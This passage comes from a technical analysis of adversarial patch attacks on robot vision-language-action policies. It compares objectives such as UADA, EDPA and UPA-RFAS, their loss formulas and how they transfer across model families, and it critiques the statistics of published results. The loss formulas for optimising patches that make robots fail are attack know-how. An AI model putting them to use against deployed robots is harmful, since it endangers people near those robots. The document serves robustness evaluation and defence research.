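Placement is the most likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues choose a fixed site for each suite where the patch covers neither an object nor the robot, and Lu and colleagues also use fixed sites that avoid objects. Pang and colleagues draw a new location at random for every episode. Their patch is 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 frame, so it overlaps an object 20 pixels wide near the centre in about 16% of placements. A typical task involves at least two objects and an arm that moves across the frame, so a random patch will often cover something important. The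 two studies also differ in their clean rates and in how they generate the noise, so placement may not explain the whole gap.

A noise patch can lower the success rate even when its site is carefully chosen. The rate fell by 13.5 points on Spatial, but by no more than about 3 on any of the other three suites. The standard deviation of the failure rate across Spatial's ten tasks also rose, from 10.2 points without a patch to 24.2 with noise, which suggests that the patch got in the way on a few tasks and hardly affected the rest. An average loss of 5 points can therefore hide a serious loss on some tasks.

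Total drops from the two studies are not comparable because a patch that can land on the bowl starts with an advantage of about 15 points over one that cannot.

### A six-point drop on π0

Patches optimised against OpenVLA lose most of their effect on π0, so the remaining damage could be due to chance as well as occlusion. Lu and colleagues tested their attack, UPA-RFAS, and six versions of older attacks on π0 in LIBERO. They optimised one set of patches on simulated frames and another on real recordings from BridgeData V2, and tested both sets in simulation.

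| Patch on π0 | Optimised on simulated frames | Optimised on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| UPA-RFAS | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Best older attack | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Average of six older attacks | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Weakest older attack | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Each suite has ten tasks with ten trials each, so every success rate comes from 400 rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of a success rate s over n of them is

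$$
\mathrm{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}
$$

This gives 1.36 points for the clean rate of 92.0%, 1.73 for UPA-RFAS at 86.0%, and 1.60 for the best older attack at 88.5%. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

- Clean against UPA-RFAS: a gap of 6.0 points with a standard error of 2.20, or 2.7 standard errors.
- Best older attack against UPA-RFAS: a gap of 2.5 points with a standard error of 2.36, or 1.1 standard errors.

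If the patch had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the first less than 1% of the time, and one as large as the second about 29% of the time. So π0 probably did worse with the patch in view, but these rollouts don't establish that UPA-RFAS transfers better than the older attack. The patches optimised on real recordings give firmer results, with gaps of 3.7 and 2.3 standard errors.

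One older attack scored 93.5%, which is 1.5 points above the clean rate. A patch is unlikely to help a robot, and the difference is only 0.8 standard errors, so it is probably measurement noise. Any single entry in the table could be off by a similar amount.

More seriously, the table has no row for an unoptimised patch. Noise lowered OpenVLA's score by about 5 points at fixed sites. If it lowered π0's score by the same amount, it would account for almost all of the six-point drop on simulated frames. The older attacks can serve as a rough control if we assume that they don't transfer to π0 at all. π0's score under UPA-RFAS is below its average under those attacks by 4.3 points (2.3 standard errors) in one column and 6.8 points (3.5 standard errors) in the other. I take this as moderate evidence of a small real transfer. It can't replace the missing row, because an optimised patch is not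 always more harmful than noise. In Tae and Lee's tests, EDPA made π0.5 fail 1.5% of the tasks it could otherwise do, while noise made it fail 6.5%.

#### What the independence assumption leaves out

The 400 rollouts are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends calculating the standard error from clusters of related questions and, where two models answered the same questions, from the paired differences. The equivalent here is to subtract the attacked success rate from the clean one for each task and measure how much the 40 differences vary.

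This can make the result either less or more certain. If the patch ruins a few tasks and leaves the others alone, the average drop depends heavily on which tasks are in the benchmark. If the differences for two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, then with ten attempts per task the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the gap between clean and UPA-RFAS shrinks from 2.7 standard errors to 2.0. Pairing usually has the opposite effect. If both conditions start from the same arrangement of objects, the hard arrangements lower both rates together, and the difference is more certain than the simple formula implies. Lu and colleagues publish averages per suite, which are not detailed enough to tell which effect is larger.

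The formula also fails near 0% and 100%, where many white-box results lie. For example, it gives a standard error of zero for 400 failures in 400 rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals in such cases. If a sticker makes a real robot fail 20 times out of 20, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate has a lower limit of 83.2%.

### Several patches instead of one

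More rollouts measure one patch more precisely, but a claim about an attack method covers all the patches the method might produce. The optimiser starts from random pixels or draws frames in random order, so runs with different seeds give different patches.

Attack success can vary widely between patches from different seeds. Tae and Lee ran UADA, an attack from Wang and colleagues that maximises the error in the predicted movements, directly on π0.5 with three seeds. On Spatial, the mean relative attack success was 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. One patch at 100% and two at 2% would give the same figures, so the mean may not be close to the result for any single patch. On the other suites, the standard deviation ranged from 30.2 to 47.4 points.

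With m patches and n rollouts for each, the variance of the average is roughly

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{m} + \frac{\overline{s(1-s)}}{mn}
$$

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between patches and the bar denotes an average over patches. For values of 100%, 2% and 2% with 100 rollouts each, the first term alone gives a standard error of about 33 points, and the second adds less than one. Running a million rollouts per patch would barely help. A researcher who had tried only one seed would have reported either a devastating attack on π0.5 or a useless one.

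Policies can also vary between training runs. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns that its confidence intervals do not cover this variation, only the variation between rollouts. A victim policy retrained from a different seed might respond differently to the same patch.

Pang and colleagues optimised five patches but give only the mean. Lu and colleagues' π0 table has one figure per condition and no spread between patches. Their "±" for OpenVLA is the variation across tasks that Wang and colleagues reported, and readers who mistake it for variation between seeds will misjudge how reliable the method is.

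When patches vary widely in how well they transfer, the average can understate the threat, because an attacker who can test patches on the victim model can make ten and keep the best. An attacker with access only to the proxy must choose by the proxy's score, and would need to know whether the patches that score best there also transfer. A report should therefore give the result for each patch along with the average.

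### How many rollouts a 5-point effect takes

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates s₁ and s₂, at the usual 5% significance level. With independent rollouts, the number needed in each condition is about

$$
n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)\big]}{(s_1 - s_2)^2}
$$

Detecting a fall in success rate from 92% to 87% takes about 590 rollouts per condition. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560, because measured success rates vary most near 50%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed, because the formula divides by the difference squared. *Physical AI* gives about 356 rollouts per policy to distinguish 60% from 70%.

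With 400 rollouts per condition, as in the π0 table, the chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 92% to 87% is about 64%. With the 100 rollouts of a single suite, it is about 21%, so differences of a few points between suites mean very little. Results for single tasks are even less certain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the margin of error for ten trials of one task at about 30 points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It advises running at least 100 trials before drawing conclusions about individual tasks.

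Starting both conditions from the same initial states can reduce the number of rollouts needed. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs in which one rollout succeeds and the other fails. *PhAIL* estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 pairs, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the number depends on how often the two outcomes disagree. If they disagree in 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough. If the outcomes were independent, with success rates of 92% and 87%, they would disagree in 19% of pairs, and the number needed would again be about 590. A policy such as π0 starts each action from random noise, so even two clean rollouts from the same state can end differently, which limits how much pairing can reduce the number.

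Another way to reduce the number of rollouts is to check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This requires a test designed for repeated checking, because otherwise each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports using up to 70% fewer rollouts with such a test, partly because the test also uses how far the robot got with each task.

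A test of transfer should mainly compare the optimised patch with noise. On a policy with a success rate around 90%, detecting a drop 5 percentage points larger than the one noise causes takes roughly 1,200 independent rollouts, half of them with noise. Dividing the other 600 among six patches optimised from different seeds, 100 each, also gives a first estimate of the variation between seeds. If that variation is large, the researcher needs more patches.

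## Which attack objectives overfit

Success on the proxy is a poor guide to whether an objective overfits, because nearly every published objective reduces OpenVLA's success rate to nearly zero. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) reran seven objectives on OpenVLA using frames from LIBERO's Spatial suite. Patches from four of the best known (UADA, TMA, EDPA and UPA-RFAS) left OpenVLA with a success rate of 1% or less in every suite. Clear differences between the objectives appear only when the patches are tested on other models.

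Attack objectives differ mainly in where the attacker measures the loss, which determines what the victim model must share with the proxy for the patch to transfer.

| Objective | Loss measured on | What the victim would have to share |
|---|---|---|
| UADA, UPA, TMA | Predicted movements | The whole route from the patch's pixels to a wrong movement |
| EDPA | Encoder features | The encoder's response to the patch |
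| UPA-RFAS | Features, attention and word similarity | The encoder's response, and to a lesser extent how words and image squares interact |

### Losses on the predicted movements

Wang and colleagues compute their losses at the very end of the policy, on the seven numbers that OpenVLA outputs at each time step. UADA, the untargeted action discrepancy attack, pushes each number towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins for each number, and a hard choice like that gives no useful gradient, so the loss uses the average bin value weighted by the model's probabilities. If p_{i,k} is the probability of bin k for component i, b_k is the bin's value and a_i^far is the farther end of the range, the attacker minimises

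$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = \sum_{i} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{256} p_{i,k}\, b_k - a_i^{\text{far}} \Big)^2
$$

UPA, the untargeted position-aware attack, uses only the three displacement components. It penalises the patched movement for pointing in the correct direction and for being close to the correct movement. TMA, the targeted manipulation attack, raises the probability of one chosen bin, such as the bin for no movement. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues adapted UMA, an attack on classifiers, which lowers the probability of the correct bin regardless of how far away the replacement is.

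To measure the damage, they define a normalised action discrepancy (NAD). This is the error in each component as a share of the largest error possible, averaged over the components under attack:

$$
\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} \frac{|a_i^{\text{adv}} - a_i|}{\max\big(|a_i - a_i^{\min}|,\; |a_i - a_i^{\max}|\big)}
$$

Suppose a component ranges from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.2, so a patch that changes the output to −0.4 produces a discrepancy of 0.6/1.2, or 50%.

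A larger discrepancy doesn't reliably mean more failed tasks. In the simulated tests, a UMA patch with a NAD of 11.4% made OpenVLA policies fail 99.5% of the time, while a UPA patch with a NAD of 14.5% made them fail 89.7% of the time. The gap between J and J_eval therefore exists even when the model stays the same.

#### Why a token loss might tie a patch to one head

π0 doesn't choose among bins, so Wang, Li and Xu left UADA, UPA and TMA out of their tests on it. An attacker can get around this by adapting the loss, as Tae and Lee did when they ran UADA on π0.5.

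A token loss can also overfit to the proxy model, because its gradient passes through the language model and the 256 vocabulary entries that OpenVLA's developers overwrote. The optimiser can exploit anything specific to these components, including peculiarities of the last layer that other policies need not share. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about action losses in general. They also point out that the distribution of movements depends on the robot's body and its training data, so even two policies with the same kind of head may map the same internal error to different movements.

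Their evidence is a comparison across 12 victim models. Their own patch, which targets how a policy perceives its arm, caused an average failure rate of 63.68%, which is 43 to 45 percentage points higher than the older attacks. But the new attack differs from the older ones in both what it targets and where it measures the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the action head as the cause.

#### Action losses transfer better than this predicts

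The cleanest test of the argument uses a victim with the same encoder as the proxy but a different head. OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim and colleagues made by fitting OpenVLA with a regression head, comes close. Lu and colleagues found that UADA patches made on OpenVLA lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98.25% to 41.25%, even though UADA's loss is defined on bins and OpenVLA-OFT has none.

Wang, Li and Xu added a penalty to UADA for changing the encoder's features in the image squares that show the robot. As they increased the penalty, the attack on OpenVLA weakened until it was about as harmful as random noise. Much of the attack's effect therefore seems to come from corrupted encoder features, which a fine-tuned relative inherits, even though UADA measures its loss on the movements. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they tested only one suite and any added constraint weakens an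 attack to some degree.

The three action losses also differ in how well their patches transfer. Wang and colleagues made one set of patches on the original OpenVLA with real recordings from BridgeData V2, then tested them on the four policies fine-tuned for LIBERO. UADA patches still caused failure rates of 96.8% to 100%. UPA's failure rate was 70.7%, compared with 89.7% when the proxy was a LIBERO policy. TMA's ranged from 51.0% to 88.6%, depending on which component it targeted. All of these policies have the same action head, so differences in the head can't explain the spread.

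Results on less related models are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried their patches on LLaRA, a separately developed policy, where the largest increase in the failure rate at each of four difficulty levels was between 6 and 15 points. They did not test a noise patch on LLaRA, and noise alone can raise the failure rate by that much.

Pang and colleagues compared against noise when they tested UADA patches from OpenVLA on π0.5. The patch optimised on real recordings lowered the success rate to 82.9%, 11.7 points below the rate with noise. They also optimised patches on features of PaliGemma, the model π0.5 was built on, but none of these lowered the rate below 92.2%, which is 2.4 points below noise. If measuring the loss on actions, as UADA does, were the main cause of overfitting, the UADA patch should have transferred worse than the PaliGemma patches. However, the proxies also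 differed, since OpenVLA had been trained to control robots and PaliGemma had not. The result may reflect the proxy more than the loss, and separating the two effects would require testing both losses on both proxies.

### Losses on encoder features

EDPA, the embedding disruption patch attack, measures nothing after the encoder. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine two losses. Write p_i for the embedding of image square i without the patch, p′_i for its embedding with the patch in view, and w_j for the embedding of word j in the instruction. With N squares and M words, the losses are

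$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(p_i, p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i, p'_j)/\tau)}
$$

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big|
$$

and the attacker maximises a weighted sum of them. (The paper prints the two formulas under each other's headings.) The patch loss is low when each square still resembles its own clean version more than it resembles any other square, so maximising it scrambles the model's record of what is where. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The alignment loss grows when the patch changes how similar the squares are to the words, for example when the square showing the bowl is no longer close to "bowl".

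"Model-agnostic" in the title means that an attacker can use the same method on any policy whose encoder weights are available, without knowing the action head or the robot. Xu and colleagues' main results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 come from patches made on those same models, so the results don't measure transfer to other models.

The paper's appendix tests transfer directly, by making patches on the base model and trying them on its fine-tuned descendants. The paper reports that the failure rate rose by 49.8 points for OpenVLA, 27.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 9.3 for π0. Those figures include the damage that noise does. The table subtracts that damage, using averages over the four LIBERO suites.

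| Victim | Excess drop, patch made on the victim | Excess drop, patch made on its base model | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53.3 points | 28.4 points | 53% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.5 points | 15.5 points | 31% |
| π0 | 26.7 points | 4.5 points | 17% |

Between half and five sixths of the optimised effect disappeared during ordinary fine-tuning, even though every victim started from the proxy's weights. A feature loss therefore does not protect against overfitting. Part of the decline for OpenVLA-OFT could instead come from its added wrist camera, which its base model never had.

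The details of the feature loss also matter. Pang and colleagues ran attacks with several feature losses on Prismatic-7B, the ancestor of OpenVLA and UniVLA. The feature part of UPA-RFAS had an excess drop of 7.5 points on OpenVLA and 11.7 on UniVLA, compared with 2.8 and 8.5 for EDPA. Pang and colleagues' own vision loss reached 13.5 and 19.5. It resembles EDPA's patch loss, but adds a term that keeps reducing each square's similarity to its clean version even after the squares are thoroughly scrambled.

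Pang and colleagues also measure their loss after the projector. They argue that EDPA is weaker partly because it acts before the projector, which may cancel some of the disruption. But Xu and colleagues define their encoder to include the projector. The version of EDPA that Pang and colleagues tested may therefore be weaker than the original, so I treat the gap between the two methods as provisional.

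#### Does a hardened encoder protect other models?

Xu and colleagues also propose a defence, which retrains the encoder on the patches that EDPA produces along the way. Write E₀ for the original encoder, E for the retrained one, v for a camera frame and v ⊕ δ for the same frame with a patch. The retraining minimises

$$
\alpha\,\|E(v) - E_0(v)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta) - E_0(v)\|^2
$$

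The first term keeps the features of clean frames at their original values, so the rest of the policy needs no retraining. The second pulls the features of patched frames back to their clean values. The patch restarts from random pixels at regular intervals so that the encoder learns to ignore more than one pattern.

Xu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA against three kinds of patch. The last two columns show the excess drop divided by the success rate under noise, because noise became much less harmful.

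| Patch | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Noise-surviving successes removed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% | | |
| Noise | 46.7% | 27.2% | | |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 100% | 53% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 95% | 47% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% | 95% | 70% |

Training on EDPA's patches helped as much against UPA as against EDPA itself, but less against UADA. UPA and UADA both compute their loss on actions, so the type of output an attack's loss is computed on doesn't reliably predict whether this defence will stop it. Still, the protection against UPA suggests that an action loss and a feature loss can exploit some of the same weaknesses in an encoder.

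These results are ambiguous because Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they made new patches on the hardened encoder. If they reused the old ones, the experiment is a transfer test, with the original encoder as the proxy and the hardened one as the victim. The lower failure rates could then mean only that the old patches had overfitted to the original encoder. An attacker with the hardened encoder's weights might find another patch that works just as well.

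The experiment doesn't show that hardening one model protects another. The retrained encoder fits OpenVLA, and a team with a different policy would have to repeat the procedure. Training on OpenVLA's patches could save effort, but those patches are useful only to the extent that they transfer. If a patch made on OpenVLA hardly moves the other encoder's features, then E₀(v ⊕ δ) is already close to E₀(v), the second term starts near zero, and there is almost nothing to learn. The encoder would remain vulnerable to patches made specifically for it. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping one bank of training patches per ancestor, which is more promising because the policies are related, though they haven't tested it.

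### Features, attention and semantics combined

UPA-RFAS, the attack of Lu and colleagues, starts from a feature loss with two parts. The first part sums the absolute changes in the features after the projector, which their linear-alignment bound is meant to justify. The second is a contrastive loss with the same form as EDPA's patch loss, but it compares whole frames in a batch instead of squares within one frame. Lu and colleagues say the first part controls how far the features move and the second controls the direction.

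Three further components are supposed to help the patch transfer:

- **A hardening step.** Before each round of updates to the patch, the attacker adds a faint perturbation to every frame, chosen to reduce the feature loss and so undo some of the patch's effect. The patch then has to work despite it, as it would on a slightly robust proxy.
- **An attention loss.** This picks out the instruction tokens that attend most strongly to the image, and increases the attention they pay to the patch compared with everything else in view.
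- **A semantic loss.** This moves the patch's embedding towards general words for actions and directions, such as "open" or "left", and away from the current instruction.

The attention and semantic losses depend more on the victim resembling the proxy than the feature loss does. Attention patterns and word embeddings are specific to a particular language model, so these two losses may not work against a policy that uses a different one.

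#### Transfer from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT

Lu and colleagues tested one OpenVLA-OFT victim policy trained jointly on all four LIBERO suites and four victim policies trained on one suite each. The table gives average success rates. For the older objective, it uses the strongest of six versions of UMA, UADA and TMA.

| | Joint policy, simulated frames | Joint policy, real recordings | Suite-specific policies, simulated frames | Suite-specific policies, real recordings |
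|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 98.25% | 98.25% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Best older objective | 41.25% | 65.0% | 60.75% | 84.5% |
| UPA-RFAS | 5.75% | 40.25% | 43.5% | 61.5% |

The paper labels the columns for real recordings "physical", which is easy to misread. Only the training images came from a real robot, and the tests took place in the LIBERO simulator, so the clean rates are identical in both settings. The proxy changes as well: the simulated patches come from an OpenVLA policy fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite, and the others from the original OpenVLA. The difference between the columns is therefore an effect of images and proxy together. (The paper's few trials on a real robot are separate.)

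UPA-RFAS beats the best older objective by 17 to 36 points, far more than chance would produce with 400 rollouts per result. Occlusion can't explain its full effect either. Lu and colleagues list no noise patch for these victim models, but in Xu and colleagues' tests, noise lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by about 11.5 points.

The averages obscure a large difference between the suite-specific policies. The simulated UMA and UADA patches left the policy trained for Long with a success rate of 3% or 4%, about the same as UPA-RFAS. They left the other three policies with 80% to 81% on average, compared with 57% for UPA-RFAS. The proxy had been fine-tuned on Long, and the attacker had used frames from Long. When Lu and colleagues made the same kinds of patch on the original OpenVLA with real recordings, the Long policy kept a success rate of 80% to 90%.

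Much of the apparent transfer of the older objectives therefore depends on the victim being trained on the same tasks as the proxy. Anyone who tested only the Long policy would conclude that UADA and UPA-RFAS transfer equally well.

#### What the ablation supports

Lu and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the success rate of the suite-specific policies, using patches optimised on real recordings. A higher success rate means a weaker attack.

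| Version of UPA-RFAS | Victim success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.5% |
| Without the hardening step | 62.25% |
| Without the attention loss | 62.5% |
| Without the semantic loss | 63.5% |
| Without the absolute-change part of the feature loss | 64.0% |
| Without the contrastive part of the feature loss | 70.75% |
| Without the whole feature loss | 85.75% |

The attack depends almost entirely on the feature loss. Removing it weakens the attack by 24 points, or about eight standard errors. Removing any one of the hardening step, the attention loss or the semantic loss changes the result by at most 2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 3.4 points for such a difference with 400 rollouts per version. Lu and colleagues write that dropping any of the three "consistently weakens the attack", but these figures are equally compatible with none of them having any effect.

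The last row removes slightly more than its label suggests, because the hardening step works by lowering the feature loss and can't run without it. Only the attention and semantic losses remain. Together they lowered the victims' performance by 11.25 points, about as much as noise lowered OpenVLA-OFT's in the tests of Xu and colleagues. The two studies place their patches differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but there is no good evidence here that the attention and semantic losses transfer at all on their own.

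Other results in the paper are evidence against a large role for either the hardening step or the semantic loss. Lu and colleagues tried five strengths of hardening, and the success rate stayed between 58.0% and 62.75%. They report that a middle strength worked best, which would fit Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust proxies are best, but the whole range is only 1.4 standard errors wide.

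Replacing the mixed word list in the semantic loss with action words alone raised the success rate to 71.25%, and using direction words alone raised it to 75.0%. Without the semantic loss, the rate was 63.5%, so a poorly chosen list seems to be worse than none. Either the wrong words steer the patch away from a good solution, or two optimisation runs can differ by ten points by chance. If the difference is due to chance, the 9-point effect of the contrastive part is also in doubt, but the 24-point effect of the whole feature loss is still well above that variation. Repeating each version with several seeds would distinguish between these explanations.

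Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern with different losses. Their vision loss alone brought OpenVLA down to 35.5%, and adding a semantic loss lowered that only to 33.2%.

The ablation supports part of Lu and colleagues' explanation, that displacing the proxy's features displaces the victim's, but only for policies that inherited OpenVLA's encoder and projector. They ran no ablation on π0, where the complete attack lowered the success rate by just six points on simulated frames, so we don't know whether the feature loss caused that drop.

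### Plotting the proxy against the victim

All the results so far describe finished patches. Saving the patch at intervals during optimisation and testing each version on both the proxy and the victim shows overfitting more directly. The two failure rates can be plotted against the number of optimisation steps. While both rise, the optimiser is finding something that the models share. If the victim's failure rate flattens while the proxy's keeps rising, the later steps are overfitting to the proxy.

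The papers above don't provide these curves. Lu and colleagues report results for the patch from the final iteration. Wang and colleagues plot NAD on the proxy against the number of inner optimisation steps. Pang and colleagues track their losses during optimisation but evaluate the victim only at the end.

Even so, Pang and colleagues have one result that shows why the test is worth running. They normally hold back the semantic loss until the vision loss has taken effect. When they relaxed this rule, the patch suppressed more of the semantic evidence in the ancestor, but OpenVLA's success rate on Spatial was 42.8% instead of 39.0%. A better score on the proxy brought no gain on the victim. (The 3.8-point difference is itself within chance for 500 rollouts.)

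These optimisers usually begin with random pixels, so the patch at step zero is a noise patch, and the excess drop is the height of each curve in the plot above its starting point. If a victim's curve stays at its starting level, the optimisation had no effect on that victim, even if the victim performs badly with the finished patch in view.

A third curve separates two kinds of overfitting. It shows the proxy's failure rate on tasks that the attacker did not use for optimisation.

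| Proxy, familiar tasks | Proxy, new tasks | Victim, new tasks | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The patch exploits something shared |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | The patch is fitting the proxy |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The patch is fitting the attacker's frames |

The last row is a practical concern. Wang, Li and Xu optimised an EDPA patch on π0 with frames from Spatial, and it lowered π0's success rate on Spatial from 95% to 72%. On Object, the success rate stayed at 95%, the same as without a patch. But Xu and colleagues did nearly the same experiment, and their Spatial patch raised π0's failure rate on Object to 30.3%, compared with 4.3% for noise. The studies may differ in patch placement, cameras or the π0 checkpoint. If a patch doesn't transfer to new tasks on its own proxy model, its failure on a second model is weak evidence about how the two models differ.

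Saturation can hide the pattern. On OpenVLA, the proxy's failure rate may reach 100% early and stay there, so both curves look flat although the optimiser is still fitting the proxy. Plotting the loss or the NAD on held-out frames as well shows the later changes. With only 100 rollouts per saved patch, the standard error on the victim's curve can be as large as 5 points, so a small peak followed by a small decline is probably chance.

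If the victim's curve peaks and then falls, the researcher should report both the peak and the final value. An attacker who can't test on the victim can't tell when to stop, so the final patch is closer to what they would use. The peak shows what they could achieve by stopping at a lucky time. The researcher should measure it again with fresh rollouts, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.

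## Testing on related and unrelated models

The failure curve depends on which victim model the researcher picks. A patch made on OpenVLA could defeat a dozen policies by exploiting a quirk of one pretrained model, if all twelve derive from that model. The first step in choosing victims is therefore to check which pretrained model each one derives from.

### Where the policies come from

The table lists policies that researchers have used as proxies or victims. The rows for CronusVLA are based on *CronusVLA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the ancestry of UniVLA and π0.5 comes from Pang and colleagues, and the description of MolmoAct comes from *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

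| Policy | Ancestor | Vision encoder | Language model | Action head | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 7B | Discrete tokens | 27 Open X-Embodiment datasets, then LIBERO |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Prismatic-7B, through OpenVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 7B | Regression | As OpenVLA |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 7B | Latent actions, decoded into movements | Videos without action labels, then LIBERO |
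| CronusVLA 7B | Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 7B | Diffusion | OpenVLA's 27 datasets, then BridgeData V2 and Fractal |
| CronusVLA 0.5B | A smaller Prismatic model | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Diffusion | As CronusVLA 7B |
| π0 and π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | Gemma | Flow matching | Their developers' own recordings and public ones |
| MolmoAct | Molmo | Molmo's | Molmo's | Discrete tokens, after a predicted path | Robot recordings, including RT-1's for one checkpoint |

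Neither the 7B nor the 0.5B version of CronusVLA counts as unrelated to OpenVLA, although the design looks independent. CronusVLA uses several recent camera frames instead of one, and its decoder refines noise into movements, much as flow matching does. But Li and colleagues trained the 7B version by OpenVLA's recipe, on the same datasets and with the same components, before adding the new decoder. The 0.5B version started from a checkpoint called *OpenVLA 0.5B (Prismatic)*, which came from a small Prismatic model built for MiniVLA, a compact version of OpenVLA from the Stanford AI Lab. This version does at least have a different language model and projector from OpenVLA's.

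For a patch made on OpenVLA, the available victims can be ordered from closest to most distant:

1. OpenVLA itself, with the same weights.
2. Policies trained further from OpenVLA's weights, such as OpenVLA-OFT.
3. Policies that share OpenVLA's ancestor but had separate robot training, such as UniVLA.
4. Policies that share a component but not the ancestor. π0 has a SigLIP encoder, as OpenVLA does, and CronusVLA 0.5B has both of OpenVLA's encoder types.
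5. Policies with no common ancestor, such as Octo, although it shares some training data with OpenVLA.

### Twelve victims from one family

Fu and colleagues tested their patch on 12 victim models and describe the result as transfer across architectures. The models have three kinds of action head, but all 12 come from the Prismatic family. The headline failure rate of 63.68%, for a patch made on the original OpenVLA with real recordings, is an average of three very different results.

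| Victims | No patch | Noise patch | Optimised patch | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four OpenVLA policies | 25.6% | 31.9% | 99.8% | 67.9 points |
| Four UniVLA policies | 5.1% | 6.9% | 73.5% | 66.7 points |
| Four CronusVLA policies | 8.3% | 9.6% | 17.8% | 8.3 points |

The middle three columns are failure rates. The CronusVLA victims are probably the 7B version, because they completed 86.2% of the Long tasks without a patch, whereas Li and colleagues report 59.5% for the 0.5B version. If so, CronusVLA is at least as closely related to OpenVLA as UniVLA is, yet its excess drop is only an eighth of UniVLA's. Ancestry therefore gives only a first guess of how well a patch will transfer.

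The extra camera frames are an unlikely explanation. The later version of the CronusVLA paper, *Towards Efficient and Robust Manipulation via Multi-Frame Vision-Language-Action Modeling* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), argues that a policy can infer the right movement from earlier frames when the current one is corrupted. But a sticker on the table appears in every frame, so the earlier frames are corrupted too. The diffusion decoder may have reduced the patch's effect, or the last round of training, which updated the whole network, may have changed the features that the patch exploits. Comparing CronusVLA's features with and without the patch would help distinguish these explanations, because the decoder runs after the features are computed.

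Results also vary within a family. The same OpenVLA patch made UniVLA's Object policy fail every time but its Goal policy only 17.8% of the time. A patch made on the Object policy raised the Goal policy's failure rate to 78.0%, which is higher than the 63.8% that Fu and colleagues achieved with a patch made on the Goal policy itself. So the Goal policy was vulnerable, but the OpenVLA patch mostly failed to exploit the weakness. A researcher who tested that patch only on the Goal policy might have called UniVLA robust.

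#### Checking that the patch works at all

A patch's failure on a distantly related model is informative only if the patch works on a closely related one. In the same experiment with real recordings, Fu and colleagues also ran UADA, which raised the failure rate of the four OpenVLA policies only 4 points above noise. Wang and colleagues had reported failure rates of at least 96.8% for nearly the same test. Whatever caused the discrepancy, Fu and colleagues' UADA patches were too weak for their failure on UniVLA and CronusVLA to be evidence about the effect of ancestry. Their weakness also inflates the new attack's advantage over the old ones.

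Fu and colleagues' experiment with simulated frames passes this check. UADA patches made on OpenVLA's Spatial policy caused the other three OpenVLA policies to fail 96.2% of the time, but the UniVLA policies failed only 18.4% of the time, 11.5 points above noise. This is good evidence that most of UADA's effect depends on something UniVLA does not share with OpenVLA, even though the two have the same ancestor.

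### Patches made only on the ancestor

Pang and colleagues made their patches on Prismatic-7B. They reasoned that a policy inherits two abilities from the model it was built on: perceiving the scene and finding what the instruction refers to. They designed a separate loss to disrupt each ability.

The vision loss adds a term to EDPA's patch loss. In the notation used there, with a prime for the patched frame, the attacker minimises

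$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(p_i, p'_i)
$$

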